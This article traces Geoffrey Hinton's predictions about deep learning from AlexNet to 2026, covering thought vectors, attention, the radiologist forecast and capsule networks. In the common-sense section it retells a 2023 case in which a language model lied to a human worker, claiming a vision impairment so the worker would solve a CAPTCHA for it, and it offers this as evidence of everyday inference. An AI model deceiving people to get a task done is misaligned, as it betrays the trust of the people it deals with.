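# Geoffrey Hinton on whether deep learning leads to general intelligence, 2012 to 2026

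## From AlexNet to "thought vectors", 2012 to 2015

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1970s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. For most of his career, most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end. After 2012 they became the basis of most progress in AI, and Hinton's statements about how far they could go began to reach a wide public. Several of those statements included a date, so they can be checked.

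### Neural networks, symbols and general intelligence

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight or parameter. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks, this function turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Deep learning means training a network with many layers on data, so nobody has to write rules for the task.

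Training consists of finding good weights, and the standard method is backpropagation. Several groups discovered it independently; Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the 1986 paper in *Nature*, written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, that did much to make it known. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat "dog". The training program expresses the mistake as a single number, the error. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small step the other way:

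new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. One such step changes almost nothing, but millions of them, over many examples, can turn random weights into a working program.

The main rival was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a *New York Times* history of Google's AI group, illustrates the difference with cats. A symbolic program might define a cat as having four legs, whiskers and pointed ears, and would then reject a Scottish Fold, whose ears droop. A neural network adjusts its weights over many labelled pictures instead of storing a definition. Rules worked well in chess and mathematics, where definitions are precise, but badly in translation, where a rule-based system could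 turn "minister of agriculture" into "priest of farming".

General intelligence here means the ability to do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. All of Hinton's forecasts concern whether deep learning leads to general intelligence. In 2012, the evidence that it does came from a contest in labelling photographs.

### AlexNet

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that people had labelled by hand. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones with them. A program could offer five guesses per image, and the "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network now called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the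 2012 paper they wrote with Hinton, reported a top-5 error of 15.3% for their entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features designed by people.

The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. The single network described in the paper had an error rate of 18.2%, still far ahead. It had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and it trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of its first guesses by about two percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results had kept improving as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and they expected faster hardware and bigger datasets to improve them further.

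Backpropagation disappointed its advocates in the 1980s, and many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hinton and his co-authors instead blamed a lack of labelled data and computing power. They concluded that "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. They also reported that by 2015 other groups had cut the classification error by a further factor of three.

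AlexNet was much weaker evidence about general intelligence. It learned from more than a million examples that people had labelled, and it chose among 1,000 fixed labels for still photographs. It used no language and drew no inferences, and its creators wrote that it was still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. It did establish that one general learning method could beat years of specialised engineering on a hard problem of perception. Results in speech recognition had already suggested this. Hinton later told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, that after AlexNet the big companies saw that the method would work for perception in general. He admitted that neither they nor his own group really saw in 2012 that it would work for language.

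### The sale to Google

Companies began to make offers, and Hinton had no idea what the work was worth. He and his two students set up a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it in December 2012 at a casino hotel on Lake Tahoe, as Metz describes in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021). Hinton told Mitchell that the bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London laboratory DeepMind, and that each bid had to raise the last by a million dollars. The three owners stopped the auction at $44 million because they preferred to work at Google. Google did not disclose a price when it announced the purchase in March 2013, as AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) noted, so the figure comes from Hinton, who is a good source for it because he was one of the sellers.

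At that point Hinton publicly expected major advances but gave no dates for them. He was betting on Google's team to be "the epicenter of future breakthroughs", and he told the press that he wanted to see what "very large-scale computation" could do. He was cautious about language. Three papers laid the groundwork for neural translation in September 2014, and Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that he had thought at the time the follow-up work would need at least five more years. Google moved much of its translation service to a neural network in November 2016, a little over two years after the papers, so in this early case he had underestimated the speed of progress.

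By 2015 Hinton was no longer cautious. When a writer for University of Toronto Magazine asked whether machine learning would transform everything, he answered, "Yes. And quite soon." The magazine's profile also quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an admirer of Hinton's, who thought neural networks were the closest thing yet to a thinking machine but warned that they had yet to match the mind of "even a simple critter".

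### The interview of May 2015

The forecast with a deadline appeared on 21 May 2015, in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). Computers, it reported, would have "common sense" within a decade, and people might count them as friends not long afterwards. The ten-year figure is the reporter's paraphrase. Hinton's own quoted words are looser: there was a plausible path from existing software to programs with something near the human capacity for reasoning, and "Basically, they'll have common sense." He expected progress on two old problems, natural conversation and leaps of logic. Irony would be hard, he thought, and flirtation fairly easy. (He also played down warnings about dangerous AI, a position he later gave up.)

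Hinton was confident because Google was working on ways to encode a thought as a list of numbers, or vector. He called this a "thought vector". The idea starts with single words.

Give each word a list of numbers and treat the list as a position in space, so that words with related meanings lie near each other. Hinton's example was that if you take the vector for Paris, subtract France and add Italy, you get Rome. Three invented numbers per word are enough to see why this can work:

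| | Capital city | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| France | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Italy | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Rome | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Paris − France + Italy | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The sum in the last row does not exactly equal Rome, but Rome is by far the nearest word to it. Subtracting France from Paris leaves something like "capital of", and adding Italy supplies the country. This works because the step from France to Paris is almost the same as the step from Italy to Rome.

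In a real system, the numbers in the columns start out random, and backpropagation adjusts them along with the rest of the weights until the network does its task better. In the 1980s, Hinton trained a small network this way on statements about family trees. Each statement linked two people by a relationship, and the network had to predict the second person from the first person and the relationship. There were 104 statements for training and 8 for testing. The network learned six numbers for each person, and Hinton recalled to Mitchell that some of them came to stand for nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nothing in the data named those properties. These properties were useful for prediction. For example, an uncle is usually one generation older, which narrows the answer. Later systems used around a thousand numbers per word, most of which have no such clear interpretation.

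### A sentence in one vector

Sentences are harder to handle than words, because a dictionary has a fixed number of words, while sentences vary in length and their number has no limit. Hinton's optimism was based on a translation network built by three Google researchers, one of them his former student. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes the system, which used two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM takes in a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state as it goes.

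The first network, the encoder, takes in the English sentence word by word. Each word arrives as a vector of 1,000 numbers and changes the encoder's state. After the last word, that state is a list of 8,000 numbers, always 8,000, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. This list, call it *v*, is the thought vector. The second network, the decoder, starts from *v* and gives every word in a French vocabulary of 80,000 a probability of coming first. Once it has a first word, it calculates probabilities for the second from *v* and that word, and it carries on until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence. In symbols, for a French sentence *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ:

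P(French sentence | English sentence) = P(*y*₁ | *v*) × P(*y*₂ | *v*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *v*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The decoder's only information about the English sentence is in *v*. Training on 12 million sentence pairs adjusted the weights to make the correct translations more probable. Because a translation keeps the meaning but changes the words, this favored weights that encoded the sentence's meaning in *v*.

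The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human one (higher is better). Their system scored 34.81 on an English-to-French test, while a standard system of the older kind, which stitches together stored translations of phrases, scored 33.30. This was the first time a purely neural translator had beaten such a system on a large test, but it took a combination of five networks to do it. The best single network scored 30.59. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) described the result as matching the best non-neural systems, which overstated it by about two points, since the best system of any kind scored 37.0.

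For Hinton's purposes, the contents of *v* mattered more than the score. Sutskever and colleagues plotted the vectors for a handful of phrases and found that those with similar meanings were close together, while those with the same words in a different order were farther apart. Switching between the active and passive voice made little difference. A representation of meaning should behave roughly this way, though a plot of a few phrases is more an illustration than a test.

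### From one vector to many

Hinton told The Guardian that many people would deny a thought could be captured this way, but said "there's no reason why not." The objection is partly philosophical, about whether numbers can amount to a thought at all. There is also an engineering objection, which experiments could decide: the vector has a fixed size but a sentence can be any length, so the vector must surely lose details once the sentence is long enough.

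That objection is weaker than it sounds, because *v* had enough raw capacity to hold a sentence. Picking one word from the encoder's vocabulary of 160,000 takes about 17 bits of information, so even if each of the 8,000 numbers in *v* carried only one bit, *v* could hold more than 400 words. It was harder for the network to learn to pack a whole sentence into *v* so that the decoder could find the right detail at the right moment.

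A result in the 2014 paper shows that the method had trouble with storage and retrieval. When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English sentences backwards, the BLEU score of a single network rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal adds no information and leaves the vector the same size, but it puts the first English words close to the first French ones. The researchers thought this made it easier to learn during training which words went together.

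Accounts differ on how well the network handled long sentences. The researchers reported that it did well, which surprised them because others had found that similar networks did not. Lewis-Kraus wrote that it worked poorly on sentences longer than about seven words. The researchers measured performance against sentence length and Lewis-Kraus did not, so their paper is the better guide to the test itself. Google's engineers may have had harder material in mind.

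In a paper from the same month, September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suggested that the single fixed-length vector was a bottleneck and removed it. Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every word of the source sentence. Before producing each new word, the decoder compares its current state with all of these vectors, gives each a relevance score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It then averages the vectors, weighting each by its share. Suppose it is translating "the black cat" and has so far produced "le chat". The shares for the next word might be 0.05 for "the", 0.85 for "black" and 0.10 for "cat", so the average is mostly "black", and the likely output is "noir". This method is called attention, and the network learns to calculate the shares during training.

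Attention did not immediately produce the best results. In Sutskever and colleagues' published comparison, Bahdanau's system scored 28.45, below their own best single network, though the two differed in much besides attention. The advantage of Bahdanau's system was that it stored more information for longer sentences, with fifty vectors for a fifty-word sentence.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, took the idea further. It dropped the word-by-word running state and let the words of a text attend to one another. From each word's vector, the network computes three new ones: a query (roughly, what information would be relevant to the word), a key (which is compared with other words' queries) and a value (the information the word passes on). To score how relevant another word is, the network multiplies the first word's query by the other word's key, number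 by number, and adds up the products. It turns the scores into shares, as before, and adds the other words' values to the word's vector in those proportions. In "the crane lifted the beam", the vector for "crane" can draw on "lifted" and "beam" and move towards the machine and away from the bird. A transformer repeats this process through many layers. In a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, each word draws only on those before it, and the prediction comes from the last word's vector, which has drawn on all the earlier ones.

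Hinton's mechanism was half right. Within a few years, the field moved on from the single vector for a whole sentence that he had described to the Guardian. But his larger bet, that learned lists of numbers could represent meaning without a dictionary or grammar supplied by hand, proved correct. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, recalls assuming, as most of the field then did, that people would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Language models instead develop their own representation of meaning while learning to predict the next word, and, as Wright notes, they handle language deftly. Hinton readily accepted the change of design. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he praised transformers for producing "really good vectors" for word meanings and called them a conceptual breakthrough.

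### Common sense by 2025?

Even a sound mechanism would not guarantee that the ten-year forecast would come true on time, and halfway through the decade the outcome was still open. When asked in that 2020 interview whether common sense was the next big capability to tackle, Hinton agreed that it was one of the very important ones. He said that GPT-3, the leading language model of the day, clearly understood a lot but that it was "not quite clear how much".

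Developments in the second half of the decade supported Hinton's prediction. The part about conversation came true well before May 2025, by which time anyone could hold a long, natural exchange with a chatbot on almost any subject. There were also signs of the everyday inference that people usually mean by common sense. Wright retells a case from early 2023 in which researchers had a language model hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the person asked whether the client was a bot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the person solved the puzzle. A good answer depended on what the person suspected and what ordinary excuse would settle the doubt, and no programmer had written a rule for either. This is still only one anecdote, and it is memorable because it was surprising.

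Hinton named no test or pass mark for common sense in the 2015 article, so whether all this qualifies depends on how his forecast is read. If he meant that programs would come to have *something approaching* human reasoning about ordinary matters, which is close to the article's wording, the forecast was good and came true roughly on time. If he meant that they would be as dependable as a sensible adult in any everyday situation, neither fluent conversation nor a well-chosen example can show that it came true. The looser reading fits the wording better, but it is also easier to satisfy, and a forecaster who leaves the standard open should get somewhat less credit for meeting it.

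## The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is easier to check than the one about common sense, because it was about a specific profession and had two deadlines. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. At a 2016 conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then said it might take ten, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists. He compared them to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. An essay by a trainee radiologist in The New Republic (2024) and the podcast Data Skeptic both quote the two deadlines. The five years ran out in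 2021 and the ten in autumn 2026.

Hinton reasoned that a network would gain broader experience than any human, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Four years after AlexNet, this sounded plausible. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that he found the argument compelling and that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton instead called the occasion "just a lecture at a hospital" and said he hadn't thought of his remark as a public statement, but a video of it supports Gans's account.

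Hinton claimed that deep learning would read images better than radiologists, that this would make radiologists unnecessary, and that training should therefore stop. Gans distinguishes the prediction about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which depended on much outside it. Better image reading makes radiologists unnecessary only if reading is nearly all they do and the number of scans stays roughly the same. Stopping their training also requires being fairly sure when they will become unnecessary.

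### Radiologist numbers, pay and vacancies

The available workforce figures are American, and they all go up. Some come from *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), a New York Times report from the Mayo Clinic, and *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025), an article in the magazine Works in Progress. The most recent are in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article that collected them from an economist, a recruiter and a pay survey. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Stempniak, 2025) adds a forecast by the American College of Radiology.

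| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active US radiologists | up about 10% in ten years | 2026 | Christoph Herpfer, economist, in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Mayo Clinic radiologists | up 55% since 2016, to more than 400 | May 2025 | Lohr |
| Training places | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year | 2025 | Mousa |
| Average pay | $520,000, up 48% since 2015 | 2025 | Mousa |
| Average pay | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 | Medscape, in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
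| Job postings | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open over 60 days | May 2026 | RadBoard.io, in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Future supply of radiologists | up 26% over 30 years | 2025 forecast | American College of Radiology, in Stempniak |

The two pay figures have the same date but are probably for consecutive years, since a 9% rise to $571,000 means pay was about $524,000 the year before.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of AI. The US population has aged and more people have health insurance, so demand for most kinds of care has risen. Without AI, there might be even more vacancies. But Hinton's remark implied that the need for radiologists would disappear, and ten years later hospitals could not find enough of them.

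The advice about training has turned out worst. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology training and usually one or two more in a subspecialty. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have run out of new radiologists in the early 2020s, just before what The New Republic's essayist calls the largest shortage in the field's history. The advice would have been risky even if Hinton had been right about the technology, because he allowed that it might take ten years, and older radiologists would have kept retiring in the meantime. No hospital system followed the advice, but the essayist knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

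### Why the job survived

Mousa's explanation starts with the tools, most of which answered one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) showed lung nodules. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would have received separate answers instead of a description of the image. About 60% of the programs dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Accuracy could also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labelled surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks on the scan.

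Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, it took up 36% of their time. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and occasionally talking to patients. The study is old and may not be typical. A reader commented under Mousa's article that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read images.

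Regulators and insurers slowed adoption further. In the US, the maker of an assistive tool only has to show the Food and Drug Administration that it performs as well as tools already on sale. A program that works without a doctor must also reliably reject images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones. Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, and their malpractice policies often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The physician David Naylor foresaw some of these obstacles. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, which describes two medical journal articles he and Hinton published shortly after the 2016 remark, he predicts inertia, worries about jobs and disputes over who gets sued.

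It is hard to say how much of the delay came from rules and how much from the technology. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists "in any meaningful or scalable way".

Faster reading can lead to more scans. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, and hospitals laid nobody off. In the US, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors ordered scans that would once have taken too long to be useful.

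The safety of a radiologist's job depends heavily on how much of it is reading scans. Suppose reading takes 36% of a radiologist's time, the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then takes 82% as much of the radiologist's time as before, so 22% more scans would keep the same number of radiologists fully busy. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. If AI did all the reading, it would take 56% more scans to keep them busy, or ten times as many scans if reading had taken 90% of their time.

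### Does AI read scans better than radiologists?

Hinton's prediction about image reading soon came true on one test. CheXNet, a network released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, Mousa reports. But good test results had misled people before. The FDA approved an older kind of computer aid for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 it was used on about three quarters of American mammograms. Yet researchers who analyzed 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 had found that clinics carried out 20% more biopsies after adopting it and found no more cancer.

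Results from real screening programmes are therefore better evidence, and good ones now exist for breast cancer. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI program was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly given the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

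The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed and were found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The result does rule out AI being more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set. The AI group also needed 44% less reading, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The same review covers PRAIM, a study of about 460,000 women in routine German screening, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. PRAIM is weaker evidence because it did not assign women at random.

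In MASAI, though, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, whereas Hinton was comparing AI itself with radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports mixed results on that comparison. One program working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on nine sets of test cases. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in real screening, the two performed about equally.

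Europe has nevertheless begun to allow AI to work alone on part of this task. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE certificate, which medical devices need for sale in the EU, for a program that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram, and a monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if performance drifts. National guidelines will determine whether any country uses the program this way. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*), but the program will clear only those it classes as clearly normal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that applied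 a different program to 30,724 past examinations. It found that sorting by AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Breast screening is a narrow task, and the one-question limit that Mousa described in 2025 is now easing. In March 2026, NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* described Merlin, a general model for abdominal CT scans that beat specialised programs at their own tasks. That September, the journal *Science* published work on RADAR, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou. RADAR learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and radiologists' reports on them, and it covers 146 findings. According to its developers' summary, *RADAR*, 26 radiologists detected about 10% more of the abnormalities with its help.

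RADAR also took the same reading test alone. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports in *Hinton错了！* ("Hinton was wrong!", 2026) that RADAR's average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists, and that the three who beat it were all senior. Despite the headline, this is the closest any of these results comes to what Hinton predicted. It covers a whole region of the body and came within weeks of his ten-year deadline, though it was a reading test and not a trial in daily practice.

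The evidence on brain scans is harder to interpret. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million examinations from the University of Michigan's health system. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from March 2026, on 16 of 17 groups of tasks, and scored an average of 16 percentage points higher across all 17. When a question about a normal scan wrongly assumed an abnormality in a particular place, Neuro-VL avoided confirming a serious problem 97% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.4. But Zhao and colleagues compared Neuro-VL with other AI models, not with radiologists. Radiologists' reports supplied many of the correct answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with radiologists and cannot show that the model is better than they are.

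*NeuroQA* (2026), a set of about 57,000 questions on brain MRI scans, is weak evidence on whether AI or clinicians are better at ordinary scan reading, because some of the answers depend on measurements that nobody can make by eye. Without extra training, no general model that could take in images did better than a baseline that received only the text of the questions. Two clinicians scored 48.9%, half a percentage point below that baseline.

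By autumn 2026, AI had matched or beaten most radiologists at several kinds of image reading, but no study had shown this for radiology as a whole. As a claim about reading images, Hinton's forecast was wrong after five years but partly right after ten.

### Hinton's correction

In May 2025 Hinton answered his critics in an email to Lohr. He said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images within a few years.

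The evidence on reading scans supports this defence. AI already saves radiologists a good deal of reading in breast screening, and the general tools of 2026 are much closer to what Hinton had in mind than the programs of a few years earlier, which each answered a single question. On employment, however, he has so far been wrong about the direction too. If he meant only image analysis, as the narrower reading of his remark has it, he had no grounds for telling people to stop training radiologists, who also do other work.

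Hinton gave a franker account to Big Technology in June 2026. He said he had not allowed for cheaper reading leading to more scans, and had not known enough about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton said he had been "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones and otherwise doing the rest of their work.

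That student's job was close to a single task, and Hinton's forecast fits such jobs much better than the profession as a whole. The labour economist David Autor told Lohr that such predictions often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". When software takes over one task in a job, the others remain, and people may spend more time on them. Gans and his co-authors had listed several such tasks in their book *Prediction Machines*, including choosing which images to take and overruling the program when the doctor has information it lacks. They left open whether radiologists would do them.

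Gans goes further and treats radiologists as a canary in a coal mine. He argues that if a job this exposed to AI is thriving, we should be more confident about the others. This seems too strong, because AI still reads very few scans without a doctor. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of American radiologists used AI at all. The last ten years show that a job can survive partial automation of its best-known task while demand is growing, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does nearly all of that task alone. According to The New Republic, Hinton in 2023 gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, so his new deadline falls between 2033 and 2038.

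## The 2020 claim that deep learning will do everything

In October 2020, an interviewer from MIT Technology Review suggested to Hinton that he thought deep learning would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence, and asked why he was so sure. Hinton replied that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", and immediately added that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". The headline of the published interview quotes only the first part. He gave the transformer as an example of a breakthrough and said the field would need "a bunch more" like it, particularly to get big vectors of neural activity to carry out reasoning. He said it would also need "a massive increase in scale".

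Hinton was saying that more deep learning, rather than some other kind of program, would supply whatever the networks of 2020 lacked. He was not saying that those networks only had to grow. Unlike his forecasts of 2015 and 2016, his 2020 claim had no deadline.

He measured the missing scale against the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters:

100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 175,000,000,000 ≈ 571

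Hinton said the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses outnumbered GPT-3's 175 billion parameters by a factor of a thousand, which is right to the nearest power of ten. The gap was smaller than it sounds, because model size had grown 117-fold in about a year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. Another increase of that size would have reached a fifth of the brain's total. The comparison is rough, since a synapse is more complicated than a single adjustable number.

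Hinton wanted more data as well as bigger networks, but he noted that people need remarkably little data. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has about 40,000 synapses for each second. GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, or nearly two per parameter. Networks already learned well from few examples for their size, he said, but "people are even better".

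### Symbols outside, vectors inside

Hinton's confidence came from his view of the mind. He described an old dispute in cognitive science about what people do when they manipulate an image in their heads. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn thought people moved around something like an array of pixels, while his opponents thought people worked on a structured description made of symbols. Hinton thought both sides wrongly assumed that representations inside the head must look like the pixels or symbols we use outside it. He guessed that symbols exist only in the external world, and that "we do internal operations on big vectors".

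In a 2022 podcast by Philippakis and Wiltschko, *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, Hinton argued that thoughts are not made of words, even though people seem to think in them. It would be useless to tell someone that neuron 52 is active in your brain, because their brain is wired differently. Instead, you mention something in the world that would normally cause the state you are in. Someone who reports seeing pink elephants is describing the scene that would produce their brain activity, and there is nothing pink inside their head. Hinton thought we describe thoughts in the same way, by the words that might have caused them or that they might cause us to say, and that this misleads us into supposing that thoughts are made of words.

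This shows that words can go in and come out without words in between, but not that vectors never come to behave like symbols. A network could in principle learn to use some of its vectors that way. Hinton had better evidence in machine translation. He told Mitchell that turning a string of symbols in one language into a string in another should have suited symbolic AI if anything did, and networks had outperformed it even there.

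### The doubts of 2017

Three years before the interview, Hinton had sounded ready to abandon his own method. Speaking to the news site Axios about backpropagation, he said, "My view is throw it all away and start again" (Slashdot, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, 2017).

He later told the writer Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that Axios had left out the context. He had been talking about the brain, which may not use backpropagation, and whatever it does use would be worth trying in machines. To stop using backpropagation would be "crazy". This doesn't account for everything in the Axios report, in which he also said that AI would probably need entirely new methods to move ahead. But his own research fits what he told Ford, since the new kind of network he published the following month still learned by following the slope of an error. (He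 has since come to suspect that backpropagation may work better than the brain's method.)

### Capsules and GLOM

That network was his attempt to fix what he saw as a weakness in image recognition. People see a face as a whole, with parts such as the mouth and nose in a certain arrangement, and still recognise it when it tilts. Standard networks have no explicit way to represent which part belongs to which whole. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed grouping units into "capsules", each responsible for one kind of thing. A capsule outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the thing is present and whose direction gives properties such as position, angle and size.

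Suppose one capsule has detected a mouth and another a nose. The network multiplies each part's vector by a learned table of weights to predict the vector of the whole face. In effect, a mouth here at this tilt implies a face there at that tilt. It then compares each prediction with the face capsule's current vector:

agreement = prediction · current vector of the whole

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add comparison that a transformer makes between a query and a key. Where agreement is high, the network sends more of the part's output to that whole and less to others, and it repeats this a few times. If the mouth and nose are correctly arranged, their predictions agree and the face capsule becomes active, but if they are swapped, the predictions conflict.

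Sabour and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a standard network with four times as many weights. On pairs of digits printed on top of each other, the error rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. On digits with small distortions that were absent from both networks' training data, a capsule network got 79% right and a standard one 66%. These are good results on a very easy kind of image. Before the results appeared, Hinton had said in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) that the theory "just has to be right" and that its failure to work so far was "just a temporary annoyance".

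By 2021 Hinton had given up on this version. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he wrote that capsules had not scaled well to larger datasets and lacked the mark of really practical ideas, "which just want to work". He blamed the difficult choice of what should count as a separate part. For example, a car headlight and an eye look alike. If one capsule handles both, it cannot predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network cannot share what it learns about round things that come in pairs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) also reports that in a network with 16 capsules in most layers, a typical capsule in two of those layers had fewer than two destinations across all the images. The routes barely changed from one image to the next, although the design was meant to change them.

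Hinton's replacement was GLOM, which he described as an "imaginary system". It gives every small patch of an image its own stack of vectors, one for each level. A patch on the tip of a nose would have a vector for "nostril", one for "nose", one for "face" and one for "person". At each step, the network updates each vector to a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels below and above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby patches, with similar ones counting more. After enough steps, all the patches on the face should share almost the same "face" vector, while only those on the nose share the "nose" vector. These islands of matching vectors represent the parts and wholes, so the network doesn't need units reserved in advance for each possible object.

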